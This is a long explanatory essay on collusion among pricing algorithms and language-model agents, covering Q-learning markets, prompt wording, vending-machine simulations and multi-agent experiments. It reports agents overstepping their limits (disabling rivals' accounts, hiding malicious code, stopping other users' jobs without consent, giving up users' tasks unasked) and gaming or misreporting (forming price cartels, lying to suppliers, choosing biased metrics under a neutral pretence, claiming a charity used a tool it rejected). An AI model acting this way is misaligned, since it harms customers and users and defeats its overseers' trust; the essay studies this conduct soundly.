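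Profit puts every price an agent could charge on one scale, so a high price with few sales can be compared with a low price and many sales. It also makes the rewards of restraint and cheating comparable, though they arrive at different times. The threshold for the discount factor, (D − C)/(D − N), depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. With N = 6 and D = 14, a collusive profit of C = 13 gives a threshold of 0.125, while C = 7 gives 0.875. The ranking is D > C > N in both cases, but fairly impatient agents could hold the high price in the first, while only very patient agents could in the second. From the ranking alone, an agent can conclude only that the threshold lies between 0 and 1.

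Profit also lets an agent learn a market it knows nothing about. Before letting models compete, Fish and colleagues had each of five models set prices in a market with no rival, in three runs of 300 rounds. GPT-4 came close to the best price in every run, and after the first 100 rounds it earned 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of rounds. None of the other four models found that price in any run. When the researchers erased GPT-4's notes after each round, it settled on the best price in 6 of 12 runs, compared with 12 of 12 when it kept them.

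Researchers know the payoff formula and how demand works, so they can also calculate the competitive and monopoly prices they use as benchmarks, which the agents never see. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) finds the competitive price by starting from random prices and repeatedly replacing each firm's price with its best reply to the other's, until neither price changes. This works in a small market with a known formula. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) point out that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast for every large game. Researchers can therefore calculate a profit index only when they have specified the payoffs and the game is simple enough to solve.

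### The same goal in different words

A Q-learning program is trained to maximize profit, so its goal has no wording to vary. A language model is given its goal as text, and small changes to that text can have large effects on its behavior even when the profit figures stay the same.

In both of their main prompts, Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that its top priority was the user's long-run profit. In the first, they added that it should avoid "actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged it to try "possibly risky or aggressive options" to gather data, and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The first prompt led to much higher prices, in some runs above the monopoly price. The second prompt's remark about undercutting did not add new information. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether undercutting sells more, they answered yes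 in all 20 trials with each prompt. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the average price under the second prompt fell below the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether the agents' written plans influenced their prices. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all in favour of avoiding one. The researchers took three such sentences. In rounds 2 to 13 of all 42 finished runs, they replaced an agent's plans with one of the three, deleted its other notes, and let it set a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original round. They did the same with four sentences about undercutting, and over 4,032 trials the price was on average 0.038 lower. For comparison, the monopoly price is about 0.92 above cost.

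Deleting the notes could have moved prices by itself, but it can't explain why prices rose with one set of sentences and fell with the other. The planted sentences had the most effect where they were least familiar. Warnings about price wars raised prices by 0.058 under the undercutting prompt and by 0.020 under the profitability prompt, while sentences about undercutting had twice as much effect under the profitability prompt. The effects are modest, and the researchers measured only the next price. The test shows that an agent's plans affect what it charges, but not that it would retaliate against a price cut.

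In a simulated auction, whether the agents made any real profit depended on the wording of their prompts. Two agents valued an item equally and bid for it repeatedly, with the winner paying its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. Bidders told that lower winning bids bring higher profits earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more auctions earned 0.6%. Both statements are true, and both prompts made long-run profit the top priority.

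Prompt wording that should matter in theory sometimes made no difference. Fish and colleagues rewrote the undercutting prompt to say that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, which should make collusion harder. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original wording. This is a weak test, because the prompt gave no discount rate, and in this market any discount factor above about 0.4 makes collusion possible.

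Instructions not to collude have had opposite effects in different experiments. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain instruction of this kind brought prices down to between 1.03 and 1.05, close to the cost of production and well below the competitive price. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 raised its prices instead. When its prompt asked only for maximum profit, it charged 1.67 on average and reached a profit index of 0.44. With an added instruction to avoid collusion, it charged 1.90 and the index fell to 0.19. When the prompt also included Wikipedia's definition of a cartel, it charged 2.07, which is above the monopoly price, and earned roughly the competitive profit. Results varied widely between runs, but prices rose while profits fell, which looks more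 like confusion than collusion.

Tian automated the search for better wording. Two agents running on GPT-5.2 set prices in four simulated markets for 30 rounds each. Another language model then read the records of prices, profits and notes, and rewrote a page of general guidance that both agents received. It did this three times. Tian barred it from including specific prices or unusual characters, to keep the guidance from becoming a secret code. The last version advised agents to think about their price relative to their rival's, to keep a clear discount below the market leader, to avoid ties, and to stop testing higher prices after a couple of weak results.

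Total profit hardly changed, but prices became steadier. Each firm's profit moved closer to its monopoly profit, and the change from the start was statistically significant after the third rewrite (p = 0.03). Agents with the final guidance behaved similarly in four new markets with different demand.

These agents could not message each other, but both followed the same guidance, which a model wrote to raise their combined profit. That resembles one consultant advising two competitors more than two firms tuning their own software. Tian did not force either agent to deviate, so it is unclear whether the other would have punished a price cut. The method also depends on a record of profits, because the model that rewrites the guidance has no other way to compare versions.

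### When restraint earns nothing

Suppose two agents book meeting rooms in the same building, each told to find its team a room. If there are plenty of rooms, each agent fully achieves its goal whatever the other does. C, D and N are then equal, so the agents gain nothing by holding back or by cheating. If rooms are scarce, an agent may benefit from grabbing one early, while both agents holding back leaves them no better off than both grabbing early. In that case C equals N and D is higher, so the threshold is 1 and the agents cannot sustain restraint, however patient they are.

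A pricing agent always has something to gain from restraint because a higher profit is always better. Many instructions to general-purpose agents instead describe a task to finish and give little indication of how much better one result is than another. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents with their own computers and a group chat work on goals such as reducing global poverty. With such goals, Kozobarich writes, there is "often no scoreboard to consult", so the agents make up their own signs that they have finished, often bad ones.

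During the poverty project, for example, the agents built an online tool that checked whether people qualified for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and eventually told people that the charity was using it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

When one agent announced that it was finishing for the day, others did the same. No agent profited when the others stopped, and Kozobarich describes no punishment for carrying on, but to someone who measured only output, this could look like a group holding back work as a cartel holds back supply. These are field observations rather than a controlled experiment, so they show that agents can copy one another's decisions to stop, but not how often they do.

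### Harm without a competitive benchmark

Since general-purpose agents often have no such benchmark, definitions of collusion for them are based on its effect on outsiders. Hammond and colleagues say collusion generally means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. This definition still doesn't specify what the others would have had without the collusion.

For repeated games, Sivachandran and Paleja define a pattern of behaviour as collusive if the threat of punishment sustains it and it leaves a third party, such as customers, worse off than in the Nash equilibrium. The test is harm to outsiders rather than the colluders' profit, but the benchmark is still the equilibrium. Because the equilibrium may be unknown, their method lets users supply a separate rule for which actions count as defecting.

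*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion without using the agents' payoffs. It classifies each agent's output as either a "socially beneficial" action or a "self-interested" collusive one. This suits tasks such as committee decisions, where nobody can calculate an equilibrium. But somebody has to classify the actions beforehand, and two people could reasonably disagree, for instance about whether a lenient code review is harmful.

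If the agents are supposed to share an objective, that objective can replace the competitive benchmark. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that divide up work, such as software tickets or patient transfers between hospitals, under a formula that scores every possible division. It calls a subgroup collusive if its choices lower the total score by at least a set amount Δ. Suppose the best division scores 100, and two agents arrange to take the easy tickets, which lowers the total to 90. With Δ = 5, the pair counts as collusive because the shortfall is 10.

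Agents can also fall short of the best score through poor judgment, so Nakamura and colleagues recommend comparing the total with what the same agents achieve when they are not colluding. The method needs a formula for the intended objective, so a company that asks its agents to "keep customers happy" would have to invent one before it could measure any shortfall.

### Goals that collide by accident

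Two sellers who both want profit share an interest in avoiding a price war, because both would lose in one. People who write open-ended instructions for separate agents may not know about each other, and the goals they set can conflict in ways that leave the agents little to gain from cooperating.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an extreme case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started three copies of the same model on separate computers. All three worked on the same program, but each was told to move it to a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

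Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and disguised their malicious code as another agent's. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, a more recent model, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the others and then let them back in. In many of the runs that ended peacefully, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in writing, and asked for a human to intervene.

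The pricing experiments would suggest that copies of one model that interact repeatedly tend to start cooperating. Two sellers who prefer different prices can agree on one in between. The agents here had no such compromise, because the program could end up in only one language and an agent that gave way failed its whole task. All three could still gain by ending the fight, and the agents that noticed this reached a truce.

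In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents created the missing score themselves by agreeing to compare how fast the program ran in each language and let the fastest version win. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing them for that reason. The two losing agents gave up their tasks. This ended the fight, but they had bargained away their users' instructions without asking those users. Under a definition based on harm to outsiders, this truce might count as collusion.

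Most conflicts between users are less absolute. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that acted for every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. It used 77 scenarios across four settings where users' requests competed for something limited. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small to run all their jobs. The agents knew only what their users had said about deadlines and consequences. Paliskara and colleagues assigned each job a value for scoring but never showed it to the agents.

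The researchers could easily calculate the best possible plan for the budget, so they had a benchmark even though the agents had no score. Teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5. The single agent achieved 64% with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5, while teams that could not communicate achieved 7% and 2%. The single agent had received the same vague descriptions of importance, so vagueness alone can't explain the gap between it and the teams. No agent in the teams took on the job of deciding whose work mattered most. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

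In one experiment, four users each wanted a software fix included before a release, but there was too little testing capacity for all four. Teams of agents achieved about 80% of the best possible value, while a single agent achieved over 90%. The teams did the more valuable fix first in fewer than half of the pairs of fixes they completed. In a small follow-up, teams achieved 97% when the agents were told the release manager's priorities and a team leader dropped the least important fix. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader, as long as they knew the priorities.

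A clearer goal also helped in a simulated clinic, where each urgent patient had their own agent. Many agents settled for a waiting list or a later appointment. Adding instructions that ruled this out and told agents to follow up on what they learned increased the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

Other failures had less to do with goals. When agents arranged group meals and trips, someone nearly always sent one user's special request, but it reached the agent placing the order in time in only 47 to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked the order until that agent had read its messages. The request got through in 73% of them, compared with 46% in a rerun without the rule.

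Most of these are failures to coordinate, the opposite of the risk shown in the pricing experiments. The computing budget also shows why a total score is not enough to identify harm. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, even though it harmed some users.

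### Agents that do have a score

General-purpose agents are closer to the pricing programs than this comparison may suggest. Fish and colleagues note that developers train language models in a second stage to maximise people's expected satisfaction with the answers, so most models behind today's agents have learned from a score. Developers also use scores to test agents, and many agents work towards measurable targets in use, such as passing a set of software tests. Tian describes a shift towards agents that improve their own instructions, which requires somebody to choose a measure of improvement.

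The same models can coordinate readily when they have a profit to pursue. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold the same goods at identical cost, each maximising its own profit. They could not exchange messages, but they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Nothing about a general-purpose agent prevents this, so the difference lies in the task and the instructions, and is one of degree.

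But a score doesn't always create the pricing game's incentives. In training, a satisfaction score rates an answer to a user, and the model gains nothing if a rival holds back. Software tests give a coding agent a clear score, but a competitor's actions don't affect it unless the two share code or computing time. Several agents may also pursue one test score together, so none gains by cheating the others. Even when payoffs reward cooperation, agents may not cooperate. Anthropic's agents could talk to each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither does, but they all chose the same strategy, cheated at the same moment and lost most of their reward.

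The pricing results therefore carry over best to agents whose own score rises when their rivals hold back, and that see that score often enough to learn from it. An agent that bids for advertising space every few minutes and has a sales target fits this description well, but one that answers customers' questions doesn't, even if its developer scores every answer. A company can move an agent from one group to the other without changing the model, for example by instructing it to maximise the revenue from each conversation.

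## A short list of prices and an open range of actions

An agent with a sales target still has to find actions that meet it. The Q-learning programs in the 2020 market found theirs by trial and error, choosing hundreds of thousands of times from a list of 15 prices. An agent that writes emails, places orders and edits files can't try out its options like this, so any coordination has to arise some other way.

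### How fast the table grows

With m prices, n firms and a memory of k rounds, a Q-learning table covers m^(nk) situations and has m^(nk + 1) cells. In the 2020 market, that was 225 situations and 3,375 cells. Each program there updated one cell per round for about 850,000 rounds, so it updated the average cell about 250 times. The table below shows how long a program that changes its price every five minutes would need to update every cell that many times in larger markets.

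| Market | Situations | Cells | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, 15 prices, one round of memory | 225 | 3,375 | 8 |
| Three firms, 15 prices, one round | 3,375 | 50,625 | 120 |
| Two firms, 15 prices, two rounds | 50,625 | 759,375 | 1,800 |
| Two firms, 100 prices, one round | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,400 |
| Two firms, 15 prices, one round, up to 100 unsold seats each | 2,295,225 | 34,428,375 | 82,000 |

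These figures show how the same amount of experience gives a program fewer visits to each cell, on average, as the number of choices grows. They don't predict how long learning would take, because programs can settle on a price without visiting every cell equally often.

Open-ended actions don't fit in a table. An agent limited to 20-word messages from a 1,000-word vocabulary still has 10^60 possible messages. The table's cells are also separate, so a program that learns what a price of 1.93 earns learns nothing about 1.92. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which gives similar estimates for similar inputs and can therefore estimate what untried prices would earn. This works because prices have an order in which neighbouring prices have similar effects. Messages have no such order, since adding the word "not" to an email can reverse its meaning.

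A language model avoids most of this search because it tends to produce moves that people make in its training text. Proposing a minimum price is common in business, and several models have done it without being told to collude. The small models that Tran and Yu trained, by contrast, hardly ever tried a price war, even when one would have been profitable. For a language model, the number of possible actions therefore matters less than which ones it tends to try.

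### Selling seats before departure

Pricing becomes harder when stock is limited and expires. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) models airlines that each have a fixed number of seats to sell on the same flight. Each period, the airlines set prices simultaneously, knowing the previous prices and how many seats each has left. Customers of a sold-out airline turn to the others, and sales stop at departure. The same airlines then start again with a new flight.

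In theory, collusion should be impossible here. In the last period before departure, every airline cuts its price because rivals have no later period on that flight in which to punish it. That leaves no cooperation to protect in the period before, so the airlines cut their prices then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period back to the first day of sales. Limited stock also weakens punishment, because an airline with three seats left can't start much of a price war.

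Friedrich and colleagues nevertheless found that two common deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, learned to collude. They attribute this to the agents' imperfect learning and to a selling season long enough for punishment to matter during most of it. Agents can reach high prices by raising them step by step within one flight, using each increase as a signal, or by learning over many flights to start high. The trained agents kept prices high with rewards and punishments, although they could also recognise the competitive best response. The agents still colluded when the researchers changed the algorithms' settings, except when the researchers deliberately made the learning targets unstable, which led the agents to compete.

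Friedrich and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, who ran PPO in the ordinary repeated pricing game, as evidence that collusion is not limited to Q-learning tables. A neural network can evidently handle far more situations than a table. But the airlines could still only set prices, so the result covers agents in more complicated circumstances, but not agents with more kinds of action.

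Friedrich and colleagues also changed the profit index to suit messier settings. An average can hide one firm exploiting another, making a broken agreement look like a working one. They instead take the square root of each firm's index, average the roots and square the result, keeping the sign of any losses. Two firms that each score 0.1 get a joint score of 0.1. If one scores 0 and the other 0.2, the average is the same but the joint score falls to 0.05, and with −0.1 and 0.3 it falls to about 0.01.

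### What a price list settles in advance

Two agents need some idea of what cooperation would be before they can cooperate. Economists use the term focal point for an option that stands out to everyone without discussion. In a pricing game, every price above the competitive one is a degree of cooperation. The 2020 experiment offered 15 prices, running from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, with a margin at each end equal to a tenth of the gap between the two. Thirteen of the 15 were above the competitive price, so two programs choosing at random both charged more than that price in about three-quarters of rounds. This happened many thousands of times before either program had learned anything.

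The firms can also use the same list to recognize cheating and punish it. If both firms charge 1.78 and one drops to 1.70, it has undercut its rival, and the rival can respond with a lower price from the list. Neither firm has to work out which actions count as cheating or what would hurt the other.

Suppose instead that two agents handle sales for two bookkeeping firms in the same town, and each has stopped approaching the other's clients, though they have never discussed it. One agent then emails a newsletter to every business in town, including the other firm's clients. A week later it answers a question from one of those clients, then offers a discount to all new customers. Any of these actions could be a breach of the unspoken arrangement or ordinary business. If the second agent responds with its own discount, the first may take this as an unprovoked attack.

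The cost of such misunderstandings follows from the grim-trigger calculation. Suppose that in each period there is a chance q that one agent mistakes honest conduct for cheating and ends the cooperation for good, while real cheating never goes unnoticed. Cooperation is then worth (C − N)/(1 − δ(1 − q)) more than competing forever, and it holds when

δ(1 − q) ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

Misreading therefore works like impatience, because it multiplies the discount factor by 1 − q. With the earlier payoffs of C = 10, N = 6 and D = 14, this product must be at least 0.5 for cooperation to last. Agents with δ = 0.9 could still cooperate if they misread each other in up to 44% of periods, but agents with δ = 0.6 could tolerate only about 17%. Misreading also lowers the value of cooperation that survives. At δ = 0.9, a 10% chance of misreading reduces it from 100 to 81. Agents could avoid false alarms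 by ignoring doubtful cases, but a cheater would then make its cheating look doubtful.

An open range of actions also allows collusion without a common price. Of two sellers of water and soft drinks, one could sell only water and the other only soft drinks, each at the monopoly price. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) lists this strategy, called market division, among the forms of collusion demonstrated in earlier work, citing a 2024 paper by Lin and colleagues. Cheating is easier to detect than under price fixing, because a rival that starts selling your product has clearly broken the arrangement, whereas a price change might reflect costs.

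The hard part of dividing a market is starting, because sellers must do different things, whereas they can match prices by doing the same thing. If two sellers each pick one of two products at random, they pick different ones half the time. Four sellers choosing among four products all pick different ones about 9% of the time, and eight sellers choosing among eight about 0.2% of the time. Sellers that can talk avoid the problem by assigning products. In the pricing game that Anthropic ran in August 2026, one agent with access to a private channel offered in the first round to "coordinate who covers which niches".

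Agents can have a focal point even when their range of actions is open. When Anthropic asked 30 agents running on one model to build a game together, 18 of them gave their separate branches of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen any name. Agents that share a model may therefore make the same choice without being given a list of options. Here the match was a nuisance, as it would be for sellers trying to divide a market, who need to choose different parts.

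### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents on long tasks, runs a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2* that has the same profit goal as the pricing experiments but lets the model choose how to pursue it. The model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and answers customers. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and, according to TechFeed, can email one another, trade goods and send money.

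In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel there. Claude World reports that it recruited all three of its competitors, including an older Claude model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to Futurism, the price of water went to $3, and the model wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" It also steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers. A seller in the 2020 market could cheat only by cutting its price, but Opus 4.6 could keep the agreed price and still hurt its partners by raising their costs, which an agreement about prices did not cover.

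Later models varied in how much they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors did, and that it declined one as "risky and probably against the rules". By contrast, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model in its arena to initiate collusion, and that it formed cartels in nine of 12 other internal runs.

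In July, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 run competing vending machines side by side on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. The fullest account of the agents' dealings is Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch article. Each model knew that its competitors were AI models but not which was which, because they used human names. The models could also email a "management" address, which always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but never intervened.

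All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to the TechCrunch article quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, promising that they would all sell out at a profit within days. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day Opus accused Sol of manipulation, but said it would not report Sol to management because undercutting was competition, not fraud. Opus then lowered its price to $2.14, and Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus.

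A one-cent price cut is tempting because it brings a large gain and, if the other sellers only match it, a small loss afterward. Suppose customers want 100 bottles a day, buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each of three sellers earns about $21.67 a day. A seller that alone charges $2.14 earns $64. If the others match it the next day, each earns about $21.33, or 33 cents less than before, and it would take 127 days of these losses to cancel the one-day gain. If the others instead sold at cost for two days, that would wipe out the gain. The Q-learning programs punished more effectively than matching would, because they answered even a small cut with a large one.

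The agreement failed within days, but after both price cuts customers were still paying $2.14 for something that cost the seller $1.50. If cartel members cheat by a cent at a time, buyers can end up almost as badly off as if the agreement had held.

The two agents also disagreed over whether the promise was binding, and over whether Opus was breaking the agreement or only responding to a breach. Neither could doubt that Sol had gone below the agreed floor, because the floor was clear and the prices were visible. This kind of disagreement never came up in the pricing experiments.

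Across the July runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). For Opus 5 to break that many, the agents must have kept making new agreements after earlier ones collapsed. Making a new deal takes only an email, and other agents might not refuse to deal with one that has cheated before.

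It is hard to tell whether any of this raised profits. Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 is its score when running a machine alone, according to Andon Labs' leaderboard, although Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* both present it as the model's result against competitors. In the July arena, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, behind Sol's $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3's $3,200, according to TechFeed. These balances can't be compared with a competitive level, because nobody has calculated the equilibrium of a market with suppliers, refunds and emails.

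### The same arena two months later

In September, Andon Labs ran four arena games between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, and none of the models colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and had an average balance of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

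The arena rewarded high balances in both months, so the scoring alone does not explain the change. It is impossible to tell how much of the change came from Opus itself, because both the models and their opponents differed. Still, Opus 5.5 had thirty occasions to consider a cartel, so a lack of opportunity alone does not explain why it avoided cartels. Doing so does not seem to have cost it much. It earned 88% as much in the arena as on its own, compared with about 63% for Opus 5, though this comparison might have come out differently against weaker rivals.

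Opus 5.5 still lied to a new supplier while bargaining. It multiplied the prices it was actually paying by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. To exclude ordinary mistakes, the company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Whatever stopped Opus 5.5 from fixing prices with a rival did not stop it from lying to a supplier, although both raise profit.

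In its post on Fable 5, Andon Labs attributes such conduct to training. It argues that models are drawn to bad behaviour when their training environment rewards it, but seem reluctant to think of themselves as bad, so they find ways to justify what they do. This fits Opus 5's view that Sol's undercutting was only competition. But the explanation is an interpretation of what models wrote, and testing it would require training two versions of one model with different rewards and putting both in the same arena. For now, the arena shows that successive versions of a model can differ sharply in their readiness to form cartels. Opus 5 joined every cartel and Opus 5.5 joined none, which nobody could have predicted from the payoffs alone.

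### Proposing a deal and accepting one

Messages speed up agreement even when agents can otherwise only set a price. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one only matched each other's prices, which Anthropic also calls collusion. The written agreements are clear evidence of collusion. Matching is weaker evidence, because competing sellers of identical goods would also end up at the same price, though close to cost, and Anthropic does not report the level at which the prices matched.

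Zeng and Rudzicz studied an earlier step, the decision to acquire a means of colluding. They put four agents in competitive games and offered one of them a private advantage that it could share with a partner of its choice. They told the agent that the advantage was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the advantage took effect only if the chosen partner also agreed.

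Ten of the 12 models accepted the tools at least 98% of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused, and both often accepted the same capability when the researchers described it in neutral terms. The responses of newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also depended on the wording. The instruction to maximise survival and points explained part of the result for some models. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted one of the tools 14% of the time, down from 100%, but still accepted the other every time.

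These rates are weaker evidence of a preference for collusion than they seem. The ten models that accepted unfair tools also accepted fair ones, which were available to every player, in 95 to 100% of cases, so some may accept any tool they are offered. Qwen2.5-72B was the only model that accepted the fair tools and refused the unfair ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both. But when four small models went on to play with the secret tools, the allies coordinated against the other players and built a lasting lead in the score.

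The need for a second agent's consent prevented most of GPT-4.1's attempted alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer it received, but it usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, which always refused. Only 30% of GPT-4.1's attempts took effect with one tool and 3% with the other. An agent can silently raise its price without a rival's consent, but an alliance proposal can be refused, so one unwilling member of a mixed group can prevent an alliance or at least force the others to look for another partner.

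A wider choice of actions therefore affects how agents coordinate more than whether they can. Coordinating without messages becomes harder, because agents have no short list of actions that includes a cooperative move, a recognisable breach and a penalty. Where published accounts describe how an arena cartel began, it began with a proposal, as one would expect if agents with many possible actions need words to settle on one. But language models can easily write proposals, so agents that can send messages may reach an agreement in days, whereas Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds.

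Keeping the agreement is a separate problem, and a wider choice of actions makes it worse because each extra kind of action is another way to cheat, such as cutting the price by a cent, giving a bad tip about suppliers, or discounting something the agreement doesn't mention. The members would have to write a long agreement to rule out all of these, and then watch for every kind of breach. The July agents managed neither, and their agreements kept collapsing.

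How much this protects buyers depends on how the partners respond to a breach. Buyers benefit if the partners compete hard, but gain almost nothing if the partners match a one-cent cut and agree on a new minimum. Counting broken agreements would then make the market look more competitive than it is.

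## Visible prices in a steady market and hidden actions in a changing one

A seller can respond to a price cut only if it finds out about it. In the 2020 market, each program read its rival's last price directly, and demand never changed, so nothing but prices could explain a bad round. Many real sellers see only their own results. If their sales drop, a rival may have given secret discounts, or customers may have bought less.

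### Punishing the innocent

Green and Porter (1984) analysed a cartel with this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Each firm chooses how much to produce and then sees the market price, but never its rivals' output. Demand varies at random, so a low price may come from weak demand or from a rival that produced more than its share. The firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If the price falls below it, they all produce the competitive amount for several periods and then restrict output again.

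When this arrangement works, no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms still have to fight these wars, because if they excused low prices whenever weak demand might be the cause, any firm could overproduce and blame demand.

The earlier payoffs show how much noise a cartel can stand. Each firm earns 10 if both cooperate, 14 if it cheats alone and 6 under competition, and the discount factor is 0.95. Let a be the chance that honest play triggers punishment in a given period, and b the chance that cheating does. If punishment is permanent, cooperation is worth 4/(1 − 0.95(1 − a)) more than competing forever. Cheating gains 4 now but raises the chance of losing that premium from a to b. Honesty therefore pays when

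0.95 × (b − a) × 4/(1 − 0.95(1 − a)) ≥ 4,

which simplifies to b ≥ 2a + 0.053.

If false alarms never happen (a = 0), firms this patient need to catch only about one cheat in 19. With a = 0.05, they must catch at least 15.3%. With a = 0.5, they would have to catch more than 100%, so collusion is impossible. The calculation for the two bookkeeping firms assumed that real cheating is always noticed (b = 1), in which case collusion is possible only if a is no more than about 0.47.

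False alarms reduce the gain from collusion even when collusion survives them. The premium over competing forever falls from 80 without false alarms to 41 at a = 0.05. If a price war lasts ten periods instead of forever, the premium at a = 0.05 rises to 58, but the shorter war deters cheating less, so the firms must catch at least 23% of cheats to sustain collusion.

### Programs that see only the market price

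In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues put Q-learning programs into a market of this kind. Two firms each chose one of 15 output levels between 70 and 105. The competitive output was 100 per firm, and the cartel output was 75 per firm. The price was a demand level, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus the firms' total output. Each program based its next choice only on the last price.

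If both firms produce 85 and demand is weak, the price is 120. If demand is strong and one firm has raised its output to 105, the price is also 120, so the honest firm can't tell these cases apart.

The researchers ran the market with and without each complication, and measured the profit index after learning had finished:

| What each program could see | Steady demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
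| Both firms' past output | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Only the past price | 0.90 | 0.76 |

While demand was steady, the index rose when the rival's output was hidden, perhaps because a program that tracks only prices has 555 cells to fill instead of 3,375. Random demand lowered the index by 4 points when output was visible and by 13 when it was hidden, so Calzolari and colleagues attribute the difference of about 9 points to poor visibility. With much larger swings in demand, from 250 to 350, they put the effect of poor visibility at about 17 points, but the index was still 0.72.

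The noise in the main version is mild by the formula's standard. If both firms produce 85, the price never falls below 120, so a rule of punishing only lower prices would never punish an innocent firm. It would still catch a rival that produced 105 whenever demand was weak, which is half the time. A cartel would have no such rule in a market where low prices have many overlapping causes.

The programs learned a less precise strategy. When the researchers forced one firm to overproduce, the other raised its own output. It raised output more when demand was weak, because the price then fell too low for demand alone to explain. Like Green and Porter's firms, the programs also punished each other after weak demand even when neither had cheated.

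Ending a price war was harder, because a program that remembers only the last price can't tell how long the war has lasted. If it always responded to a low price with high output, the price would stay low and the war would never end. The programs avoided this by producing slightly less than would have kept the price at its low level. The price recovered a little, the next response was milder, and after several rounds price and output returned to their levels before the war.

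Calzolari and colleagues point out that a regulator might try to prevent collusion by withholding information about rivals' prices or output. In their market, this would have removed only part of the excess profit.

### Booms that everyone can see

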